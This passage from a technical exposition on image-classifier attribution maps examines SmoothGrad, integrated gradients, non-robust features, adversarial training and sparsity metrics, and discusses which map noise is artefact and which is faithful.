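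$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x).$$

The function never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like a straight line. Yet its slope ranges from 11 at $x = 0$ to −9 at $x \approx 0.00314$. If these two inputs were shades of grey, nobody could tell them apart.

Averaging the slope over Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ gives

$$1 + 10\, e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x).$$

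With $\sigma = 0.01$ the exponential is $e^{-50}$, and the average over infinitely many copies is 1 to twenty decimal places. The individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 copies is typically off by about 1, which is as large as the answer. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Fifty copies may therefore be enough for the result to look good but too few for an accurate average.

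Which slope is right depends on the size of the change. If $x$ goes from 0 to 0.0001, $f$ rises by 0.0011, as the slope of 11 predicts. If $x$ goes from 0 to 0.1, $f$ rises by about 0.095. The averaged slope of 1 predicts 0.1, while the slope of 11 predicts 1.1. The averaged slope is therefore better for measuring how the output responds to changes that a person would notice.

The average hides the ripples. They hardly matter with one input, but a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values. If each had its own ripple, a change too small to see could push all of them in the same direction. Something like this may explain why VGG-16 labelled the panda "busby".

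Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as an estimate of the gradient of a different model, smoothed by noise, and note that a larger $\sigma$ makes the map more stable but less local. In the example, the smoothed model is $x$, and it stays within 0.01 of the original. For an image network, the smoothed model's score is the average score over many noisy copies of the photograph. If that average is far from the score for the clean photograph, the map describes something other than the decision the user asked about. Anyone who runs SmoothGrad can check this, since the noisy copies have to go through the network anyway.

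Averaging can also blur a map that was sharp for good reason. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper about weather forecasting, reports that adding noise to the input of a convolutional network shifts the highlights in its attribution map sideways. If five noisy copies of an input each produce a highlight one pixel wide, and each highlight lands on a different one of five neighbouring pixels, the average is a dim smear five pixels wide.

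### Specks on an uninformative patch

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested the explanation that the noise truthfully reflects the model. They covered the top left corner of every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the same 10 × 10 square of random pixels. A network could not learn anything about the classes from this square, but the trained network's gradient maps still had specks there. The researchers concluded that gradient maps can be "untruthful", but cautioned that this does not make all noise irrelevant.

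Even the cautious version goes too far. Because the square never changed, its pixels $p$ could add the same amount $w \cdot p$ to a score in every training picture, and the network could cancel that amount with a constant elsewhere. The task therefore did not require the weights $w$ to be close to zero. If someone later altered the square, the score would change, and the gradient correctly reflects this. The specks accurately show what the network responds to, even though they are misleading about what distinguishes the classes.

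In another of their experiments, they took 100 correctly labelled photographs, switched off the network's internal activity for either the object or the background, and measured how far the correct class still led the next-highest class. Switching off the object's activity reduced this lead more. Yet the layers seemed to pass on background features about as easily as object features. In a larger network, Inception V4, the background's gradient was small near the output and grew on its way back to the pixels, because each layer multiplies it. If each of ten layers multiplies the background's gradient by 1.5 times as much as the object's, the background's gradient grows about 58 times as much overall.

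Kim and colleagues therefore proposed Rectified Gradient, which blocks weak signals at every layer during the backward pass. To test it without human annotations, they deleted the pixels each method ranked highest and retrained the model, with lower accuracy indicating a better ranking. Average accuracy was 53.9% for Rectified Gradient, 54.1% for gradient × input, 55.7% for the plain gradient and 55.6% for pixels chosen at random. Nearly all of the improvement over the plain gradient could come from multiplying by the input, which Rectified Gradient also does. Its advantage was clearer when they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels, a test in which higher accuracy is better. Accuracy was then 66% for Rectified Gradient, 58% for gradient × input and 55% for the plain gradient.

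So the cleaner map was better at finding informative pixels, though the specks could still have mattered to the original network.

### Noise from the integration path

Integrated gradients adds specks of its own. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced some of them to the half-faded pictures between the black baseline and the photograph. At each step of the fade, many pixels have large gradients that contribute almost nothing to the overall change in the output. The researchers found that these gradients tend to be similar from step to step, so they add up over the whole fade instead of canceling out.

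Take the function

$$f(a, b) = a + 6a(1-a)\,b,$$

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). When $a$ is 0 or 1, changing $b$ makes no difference. It matters only in between. Along the straight path, however, integrated gradients gives $b$ a score of

$$\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1,$$

and gives $a$ a score of 0. All the credit goes to the input that has no effect on the output at the point being explained.

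At each step, guided integrated gradients moves only the tenth of the pixels with the smallest gradients, rather than brightening all the pixels together. It leaves out pixels that have already reached their final values. In the example, the slope for $b$ is 0 at the start, so the method moves $b$ to 1 first and gives it a score of 0. Then it moves $a$, which gets a score of 1. The scores still add up to the change in the output.

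The same rule can also remove a real dependence from the scores. For $g(a, b) = ab + 0.01a$, with the same baseline and input, $b$ again has the smaller slope and moves first, so it gets a score of 0 and $a$ gets 1.01. Yet setting $b$ back to 0 would cut the output from 1.01 to 0.01. Ordinary integrated gradients gives much more sensible scores of 0.51 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

Kapishnikov and colleagues ran two tests that involve no human judgement. In one, they calculated attributions for a round trip from a photograph to two random points and back. The trip ends where it began, so every pixel should ideally score 0. On three networks, the average squared error of guided integrated gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times lower than that of the ordinary version. However, this test favours methods that keep scores small, as the guided path is designed to do.

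The other test reveals the highlighted parts of a photograph bit by bit and records how soon the network's confidence returns. The table compares the results with a measure of how well the maps match human annotations, where 0.5 is chance. Higher is better throughout. "Anchors" are points on the straight path that the guided path must pass through, so adding anchors makes it more like ordinary integrated gradients. All versions use black and white baselines. Open Images is another large collection of photographs.

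| Path | ImageNet, match with people | ImageNet, network's confidence | Open Images, match with people | Open Images, network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.667 | 0.499 | 0.572 | 0.694 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.738 | 0.516 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.714 | 0.546 | 0.639 | 0.701 |
| Guided, 40 anchors | 0.706 | 0.551 | 0.634 | 0.734 |

The guided path with 40 anchors beats the straight path in every column, which is good evidence that the straight path caused some of the specks. But on ImageNet the two measures rank the guided versions in opposite orders. A researcher who chose the number of anchors by human annotations alone would have chosen none, and so picked the guided version that is worst at restoring the network's confidence. On Open Images, the version without anchors matches human annotations better than the straight path does but is worse at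 restoring the network's confidence.

### Fine detail from pooling layers

The design of the network can also produce noise. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which shrink a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the cell that held that value. In a 2 × 2 block, a gradient of 1 becomes 1 for that cell and 0 for the other three. Average pooling, which keeps the mean of the block, would give each cell ¼.

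In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that max-pooling leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The pattern also appeared in untrained networks, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. Striding, in which a layer skips positions as it moves across the grid, adds to the pattern. The researchers therefore proposed filtering the gradient. Any map can be written as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and their method removes those finer than a cut-off.

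They argue that filtering the gradient loses little. A gradient should predict how the score responds to a small change in the picture, and the filtered gradient did this almost as well as the original, while shuffled or random gradients did much worse. But the result depends on which small changes one tries. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5, −3, 5 and −3, and the filter replaces each with their average, 1. If all four pixels brighten by 0.01, both versions predict a rise of 0.04. If the pixels alternately brighten and darken by 0.01, the original predicts a rise of 0.16 and the filtered version predicts no change.

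Whether the filtered maps were more faithful depends on the test. Muzellec and colleagues' main score combines two procedures, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the network's confidence fall quickly. Insertion adds pixels to a blank picture in the same order, which should make it rise quickly. On ResNet50, filtering raised the combined score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient, from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad and from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients. The researchers had chosen the cut-off to maximise this score, but they used other photographs to do so, so the gain in this score is real.

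A second measure, µFidelity, blanks out random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with higher attributions cause larger drops. Filtering hardly changed the score (0.40 before and 0.39 after for the plain gradient). Muzellec and colleagues blame the measure, because maps of random dots scored 0.31 on it and random blobs only 0.14. The objection is fair, but their main score may have the opposite bias. When they repeated the test with random noise in place of the missing pixels, filtering improved the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 and made its deletion score slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. A filtered map adds whole patches of the photograph at a time, and a network may recognise a patch more easily than scattered pixels, regardless of which it relied on in the full picture. Random blobs did no better than random dots on the combined score, so smoothness alone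 doesn't raise it, though it might help a map that already highlights roughly the right place.

The benefit also varied with the network. On a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, filtering raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

### Noise that changes with the model

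Training affects how noisy the maps are, which suggests that the noise does not come only from the method and the layout of the network. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training pictures made the maps cleaner, on top of the effect of SmoothGrad. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) report that adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, also tends to produce sparser maps.

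Pruning gives similar evidence. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. They repeated this until they had removed up to 70% of the weights. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. With 10–30% of the weights removed, the maps generally became more focused on the object, but at 50% and above noise began to return. For one class, a breed of dog, the plain gradient maps stayed noisy at every level of pruning.

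They also removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels and recorded how fast accuracy fell. The plain gradient did best on this test at about 20% pruning, where its maps also looked good. Integrated gradients did best at 50–70%, where its maps had become noisier again. For integrated gradients, then, the maps that scored best were not the cleanest, even though the study set out to connect clean maps with faithful ones. However, accuracy may fall faster because a pruned network copes less well with missing pixels, not because the map is better. Removing random pixels from each network would help to separate these explanations.

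These networks do the same task about equally well, and the method is the same, so the difference in noise must come from the networks. But the original network did not necessarily base its decisions on the specks, because surplus weights could make it sensitive to many pixels whose effects mostly cancel out. A clean map of the pruned network also does not show what the original one was doing, because pruning and retraining may have changed which features the network uses.

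Researchers still disagree about how to treat such noise or leave the question open. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) draw maps on training pictures to show which parts influenced the model's answer on a later picture. They write that it "remains uncertain" whether the noise in these maps reflects real features of the model or the limits of the method, and then remove it with SmoothGrad. When they kept only the top 10% of a training picture's pixels, as ranked by the smoothed map, and trained on it for one more step, the error on the later picture fell by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for random pixels. The smoothed maps therefore find pixels that matter, but the test did not include unsmoothed maps, which might have found them too.

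### Which specks are artefacts

The case for calling noise an artefact is strongest for the specks that integrated gradients picks up from half-faded pictures. With the same network and photograph, a different path removes some of these specks and improves the result on a test that relies on the network's response. The function $g$ shows that this argument does not cover everything the guided path removes.

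The checkerboard from max-pooling correctly describes the gradient, because slightly changing a cell that is not the maximum in its pooling window has no effect. It is an artefact only if one reads the map as a record of what the network has learned, since untrained networks produce it too. The rapid fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away are also real properties of the class score, but they mislead people who are thinking about larger changes.

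Nobody has shown that the rest of the noise is an artefact, in particular the noise that varies with training and pruning. A direct test would use an ordinary photograph and change the background pixels that show up as bright specks in the map, change an equal number of dim background pixels by the same realistic amount, and compare the effects on the class score. If the specks had no more effect than the dim pixels, one could safely remove them from the map. Otherwise, removing them would make the map easier to look at but less faithful.

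## Predictive patterns that people cannot recognise

Removing bright specks from a map is harmless only if the network does not use them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image classifiers use many patterns that look like random noise to people, because those patterns predict the label. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer, like the panda that VGG-16 labelled "busby". Ilyas and colleagues think many of these errors, which many researchers had treated as malfunctions, reveal what networks have learned from their training pictures.

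### Robust and non-robust features

Their definitions apply to a task with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it is correlated with the label, which means that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful after the worst change $\delta$ that someone could make to the picture, out of a set of allowed changes $\Delta(x)$. These are usually changes too small for people to notice. For some $\gamma > 0$,

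$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the class of unaltered pictures, but the worst allowed changes make its average correlation with the correct class negative, so it points to the wrong class.

Suppose one input equals the label $y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 10,000 inputs each equal $0.02y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 10,000 barely predicts the label on its own, but averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, which makes their average as good a predictor as the single input. Suppose also that someone can change every input by up to 0.05.

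| | Single input | Average of 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.85 | −1.34 |
| Gives the right label | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Gives the right label after the worst change | 97.1% | 0.1% |

Each of the 10,000 inputs changes by only a twentieth of the noise in it, but the changes all shift the average in the same direction. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so it does not favour the robust feature over the fragile one.

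### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features by building a training set in which a network had little else to learn the correct labels from. They built the CIFAR-10 version as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every dog becomes a "frog".
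3. They altered the picture slightly to make the network assign it to the target class. Spread evenly, the largest alteration they allowed would change each colour value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on this set from scratch.
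6. They tested the new network on the original test pictures, with no alterations and with the correct labels.

They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet that sorts animals into nine groups. The table gives the accuracy on the original test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
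| Altered pictures, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence, because a network that had learned from the visible dogs in its training set would label every real dog a frog and get almost every test picture wrong. To recognise real frogs, the trained network had to learn from the faint patterns that step 3 had added to the pictures of dogs.

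The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, both initially sceptical, independently replicated the experiment.

### The incompatibility argument

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful" as long as models rely on predictive features that people cannot recognise.

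1. Ordinary classifiers rely on non-robust features.
2. People cannot recognise these features.
3. A faithful explanation has to include whatever the classifier relies on.
4. An explanation is meaningful only if people can recognise what it includes.
5. So no explanation of an ordinary classifier is both faithful and meaningful.
6. Methods that make explanations look sensible must therefore hide some of what the classifier uses.

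### Whether classifiers rely on these patterns

The relabelling experiment shows that networks can learn from non-robust features, but whether they do so when visible features are also available seems to depend on the alterations. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the fixed-rule version with larger alterations and also counted how often the new network gave a real picture the shifted label, as it would if it had learned from the visible features. With a limit on the total alteration, the network gave the correct label 33.2% of the time and the shifted one 27.3%. With a limit on the alteration to each colour value, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible features had more influence in that case.

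Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. He searched for alterations that changed one network's answer while ten others still gave the right one. These alterations changed the first network's answer 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network's answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary alterations. A network trained on these altered and relabelled pictures got 2.5% of the original test pictures right.

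In another experiment, Nakkiran used pictures that were all black or all white with a little noise, and gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to reverse its answer for almost every test picture. The pictures contained no hidden pattern, so a network's sensitivity to tiny changes does not prove that it has learned one. Specks in a gradient map could also come from this kind of memorisation.

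Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful features exist and cause some adversarial examples, not all of them. That is enough for their argument about explanations, but it makes the argument harder to apply to a particular map, because each speck could come from a useful feature or something else.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned the interpretation of the experiment. He found that a network can also learn a task from another network's mistakes, or from the labels another network gives to unrelated pictures, so the relabelled set may simply pass on what the first network has learned. Ilyas and colleagues answered that this restates their own hypothesis, since the new network can learn the first one's features only if the pictures contain them. They also pointed to Nakkiran's special alterations. The labels on those pictures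 matched the first network's predictions just as closely, yet the new network learned nothing about the real classes from them.

The formal definition is weaker than the experiment. Nakkiran calls it "vacuous" because every dataset has non-robust features under it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes one way they can arise. Suppose a feature adds a visible pattern that predicts the label to a fragile one that does not. A tiny change to the fragile part can reverse the total, so the sum counts as useful and non-robust, although only the visible part predicts the label. An explanation that named the visible part would be meaningful and leave out nothing predictive. Ilyas and colleagues admit this gap in their definition, but note that such features could not have produced their results, because the alterations would have added only the useless part to the dog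 pictures, and a network cannot learn to recognise frogs from that.

Goh also checked whether the alterations added a little visible evidence for the target class. Engstrom and colleagues report that he found a small effect with random target classes and none with the fixed rule.

### Whether the patterns are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features help networks that learn from labels, but argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. For the non-robust version, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced internal activity in an ordinary network similar to that produced by the labelled picture.

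Li and colleagues then trained networks on each version in four ways. One method used the labels. The other three were self-supervised, meaning that the networks learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, or removing added noise. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

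The argument about explanations still holds, because a faithful explanation of a classifier trained on labels has to include any shortcut the classifier uses, even if a network trained differently would not use it. The shortcuts aren't specific to one network either. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs, provided that all three had been trained on labels.

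The low ratio may also have a simpler cause. Every picture in the non-robust version clearly shows an object unrelated to its label. Self-supervised training uses no labels, so nothing in it favours a faint pattern over the visible object, and the network may discard the pattern even if it is a real property of the class.

### Whether people can read them

The evidence that people cannot recognise these patterns is stronger for some adversarial pictures than for others. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that look meaningless but that networks label with confidence. When people were asked which label a computer would choose, they did better than chance for most of the pictures. But many of these pictures contain a plainly visible pattern, even if it doesn't look like an object,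 so the result is only weak evidence about alterations too small to see.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur together with larger, more readable ones. If so, a map might highlight roughly the right part of the bird even though nobody could see the small pattern there. It would still be wrong to conclude from the map that the network recognised the wing if a wing without the small pattern left the score unchanged.

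Buckner asks whether such patterns are real properties of the things in the picture or artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph. A lens flare helps to predict where the sun was, even though it is not part of the scene, and anyone who knows how a lens works can understand it. Some non-robust features could become understandable in the same way if researchers found out what causes them.

### Explanations in a form other than a map

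Jacovi and Goldberg's point that faithfulness comes in degrees weakens the third premise. Suppose 70% of a goldfinch score comes from the bird's shape and colour, and 30% from a pattern nobody can see. An explanation that reports both shares is accurate within its limits, and most of it is meaningful. It becomes misleading if it leaves out the 30%, as when someone cleans the map and presents the result as complete.

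The fourth premise treats "meaningful" as "recognisable in the picture". This is too narrow, because people can understand a quantity they cannot see, such as blood sugar. A map is a poor way to show the average of 10,000 inputs. If some of the inputs rise with the label and others fall, the map consists of scattered specks. Yet one sentence describes the feature exactly: add up these inputs with these signs and check whether the total is positive.

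For a real network, the description could give the scale of the pattern. In the *Distill* discussion, Gilmer and Hendrycks mention networks that learn from only the finest detail in pictures. An explanation might be that the network's answer changes from "goldfinch" to "canary" if someone blurs the picture to remove all detail finer than four pixels. A reader can understand and test this claim without seeing the pattern. Blurring creates an unfamiliar picture, so the tester would also have to show that it does not disrupt the network's answers in general.

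From such a description, a hospital could learn that its network may fail with a new scanner that records fine detail differently. But a doctor could not use it to check the evidence for one patient's diagnosis, because it does not identify what in the fine detail indicates the disease. So the incompatibility argument holds for explanations that are supposed to show people the evidence itself, but not for every explanation that people can use.

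The charge that sensible-looking methods hide features does not hold for every non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite SmoothGrad as a method that makes explanations conform to human expectations. It averages the gradient over noisy copies of an example, which removes patterns whose gradients fluctuate. But some non-robust features, such as the average of 10,000 inputs, have the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad leaves their gradients unchanged.

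### Adversarial training

If the problem lies in what the model has learned, the remedy is to change the model and not the map. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people who want readable explanations have to build human preferences into training. The usual way of doing so is adversarial training. For each training picture, the procedure looks for the small change that most increases the network's error $L$, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture:

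$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out why this cleans up attributions for a simple linear classifier. If someone can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$, the average push on a positive weight is roughly proportional to

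$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot x_i\,] - \varepsilon .$$

In the earlier example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.95 for the single input. For each of the 10,000 weak inputs it is −0.03, so training drives their weights towards zero.

Their proof covers only one-layer networks, but in experiments they also found sparser attributions in convolutional networks. They used MNIST, Fashion MNIST and two tabular datasets, one of mushrooms and one of emails. For each dataset, they could choose a limit $\varepsilon$ that made the attributions sparser with little or no loss of accuracy. A standard penalty on large weights worked almost as well for the tabular data but much less well for the image networks.

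Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had observed that the gradients of adversarially trained image networks look more meaningful to people. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes that follow bell curves, with averages at equal distances on either side of zero. If the inputs are independent, the gradient for each input is proportional to that distance divided by the input's variance. Adversarial training acts as though every variance were larger than it is.

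For example, if one input has class averages of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has class averages of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01, their ordinary gradients are 1 and 20, although the classes differ far more in the first input. At one strength of adversarial training, the formula of Ilyas and colleagues raises the variances to about 1.19 and 0.14. The gradients become 0.84 and 1.46, which match the visible difference between the classes much more closely. But accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 91%, because the classifier makes less use of the second input, its best predictor.

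The results for CIFAR-10 show a similar trade-off. The alterations here are limited to a total size of 0.25 or 0.5. The relabelling experiment also used the 0.5 limit.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Alterations up to 0.25 | Alterations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

A 4.5-point loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for a model that people can check, but adversarial training does not remove every unreadable pattern. After this training, a change too small to notice still turns a correct answer into a wrong one for about 20 in every 100 test pictures. Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy, however. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which it finds a perfectly accurate and robust classifier that ordinary training does not find.

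Changing only the training pictures works less well. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set with mainly robust features, and an ordinary network trained on it reached 48.2% accuracy under alterations of up to 0.25. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on similar sets with a stronger attack and a different limit, and found an accuracy of about 12% in one case.

### Training models to match human evidence

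Adversarial training does not tell a network which part of the picture to use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a more direct method. People mark the inputs that should not matter, and the training adds a penalty for gradients there:

$$-\log P_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \Big( A_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_c \log P_c(x) \Big)^2 .$$

Here $A_i$ is 1 for inputs that people have marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method can improve accuracy on new data if the training pictures contain a shortcut that the new ones lack. Ross and colleagues showed this with pictures of digits that contained a misleading patch.

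But the penalty applies only to the slope at the training pictures, and saturation can make that slope zero for an input that the network depends on. A network could therefore satisfy the penalty and still use the background, as long as its response to the background is saturated. The people who mark the inputs can also be wrong about which ones are irrelevant. If they marked the heartbeat channel in the brain recording as irrelevant, the classifier could no longer use it to cancel the noise.

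Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, found that more accurate ImageNet networks tended to agree less with people about which regions of an image are important. They then rewarded networks for matching maps of the regions that people find important. This training increased both agreement and accuracy, so a closer match with people does not have to make a network worse at its task. The increase in agreement is less surprising than the increase in accuracy, because the training rewarded agreement directly.

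### Cleaner gradients from the same classifier

Training on maps carries a further risk, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) identified in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every class score:

$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \frac{\exp \tilde S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp \tilde S_{c'}} = \frac{e^{g(x)} \exp S_c}{e^{g(x)} \sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}} = P_c .$$

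The probabilities are the same for every possible picture, and so are the answers. But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything. To make the gradient map for one photograph $x$ look like a neat drawing $v$ of a goldfinch, it is enough to choose

$$g(z) = \big(v - \nabla S_c(x)\big) \cdot z .$$

Wang and Wang's corner pixel, which raised the score of every digit equally, was a simple case of this. A training procedure that rewards neat score gradients could learn such a $g$, because $g$ improves the maps without reducing accuracy. A cleaner map therefore does not prove that the classifier has changed.

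Two checks help. The first is to draw the map for the difference between two class scores, or for the logarithm of a probability, because $g$ cancels out of both. Ross and colleagues' penalty uses log probabilities, so adding $g$ does not affect it. The second is to look at the network's answers. Adversarial training passes this check easily, since it raised accuracy under small alterations from 4.5% to 82.5%, which adding the same function to all the scores could not do. For a network trained to match human maps, higher accuracy shows that some answers have changed, but not that the network now uses the marked regions. Photographs of the same birds against different backgrounds would test that better.

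As with pruned networks, a readable map of an adversarially trained network does not explain the decisions of the ordinary network it replaces.

### Data other than images

Most of the evidence that robust models are more readable comes from images. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) states that in other kinds of data, robust features do not match human perception as they do in images, and that adversarial training can make models harder to explain. For the mismatch, it cites work from 2017 and 2018 on attacks against systems that answer questions about a text or transcribe speech. That work shows that such systems can fail in strange ways, but did not compare the readability of ordinary and adversarially trained models. Chalasani and colleagues' results for mushrooms and emails suggest that adversarial training can instead make models easier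 to explain, although an explanation with fewer inputs is not necessarily easier to understand.

There is still good reason to expect the link to be weaker for text. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore the changes in $\Delta(x)$, so it removes unreadable patterns only if $\Delta(x)$ contains the changes that people do not notice. For photographs, a limit on the change in pixel values is a reasonable approximation of this set, but text has no equally simple limit. Adding "not" to a film review changes only one word but can reverse the meaning, and a model trained to ignore all one-word changes would have to ignore it.

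## Sparsity as a preference and as a claim about the model

There are two reasons to want an explanation that highlights only a few things. A short explanation is easier to read, whatever the model does. The model may also base its output on only a few parts of the input, as an adversarially trained network does if it has learned to ignore thousands of weak ones. This second reason is a claim about the model and can be false. Many methods produce a short explanation whether or not it is true, because the user sets the length.

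### Limits, masks and a sparsity score

LIME lets the user choose how many parts of the input its simple linear model may use. With a limit of five, the explanation has five parts even if the network uses fifty.

Smallest-mask methods search for the smallest part of an input that is enough to keep the class score high. One version gives each part a mask value $m_i$, where 1 keeps the part and 0 hides it, and looks for the mask that minimises

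$$\lambda \sum_i m_i \;-\; S_c(m \odot x),$$

where $m \odot x$ is the input with the hidden parts removed. Each part in the mask costs $\lambda$, so a part is worth keeping only if it raises the score by more than that.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, proposed a way to measure how sparse a finished map is. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and divide the highest by the mean:

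$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{S_{\max}}{S_{\text{mean}}}.$$

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean is ½ and the sparsity is 2. Raising every score to the tenth power lowers the mean to 1/11 and increases the sparsity to 11. The network and the order of the pixels are the same, but the second map looks much more focused.

Gomez and colleagues took a map of a bird photograph and made four versions of it, from diffuse to tightly focused, without changing the network or the ranking of the pixels by importance. All four got the same deletion and insertion scores, because those tests use only the ranking. In a comparison of methods on one network, Ablation-CAM produced the sparsest maps, Grad-CAM++ got the best deletion score and Score-CAM got the best insertion score. Gomez and colleagues suggest that focused maps may be easier to understand, but say that this still has to be tested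 with users.

### The mean and the maximum

Suppose a model outputs the mean of 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and hiding an input sets it to 0. The output is 1, and each input contributes 0.01. An explanation limited to five inputs covers 5% of the output, and more than 75 million different sets of five would be equally good. If a map of the scores shows the highest score at full brightness, the five chosen inputs look decisive.

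The mask method does no better. Keeping $k$ inputs gives a total of $k(\lambda - 0.01)$, so the best mask keeps all 100 inputs if the user sets $\lambda$ below 0.01 and none if the user sets it above.

The sparsity score is also higher for the wrong map. An accurate map gives all the inputs the same score, so its maximum divided by its mean is 1, the lowest possible value, or 0/0 with the rescaling. A map that gives five inputs a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a sparsity of 20.

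Now suppose the output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both inputs are 1. A mask that keeps one input has a total of $\lambda - 1$, a mask that keeps both has $2\lambda - 1$, and an empty mask has 0. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the mask with the lowest total keeps only one input, although the two play identical roles. The explanation is correct in one sense, since the input it shows is enough to produce the output. But a reader could easily conclude that the model depends on that input, even though setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1.

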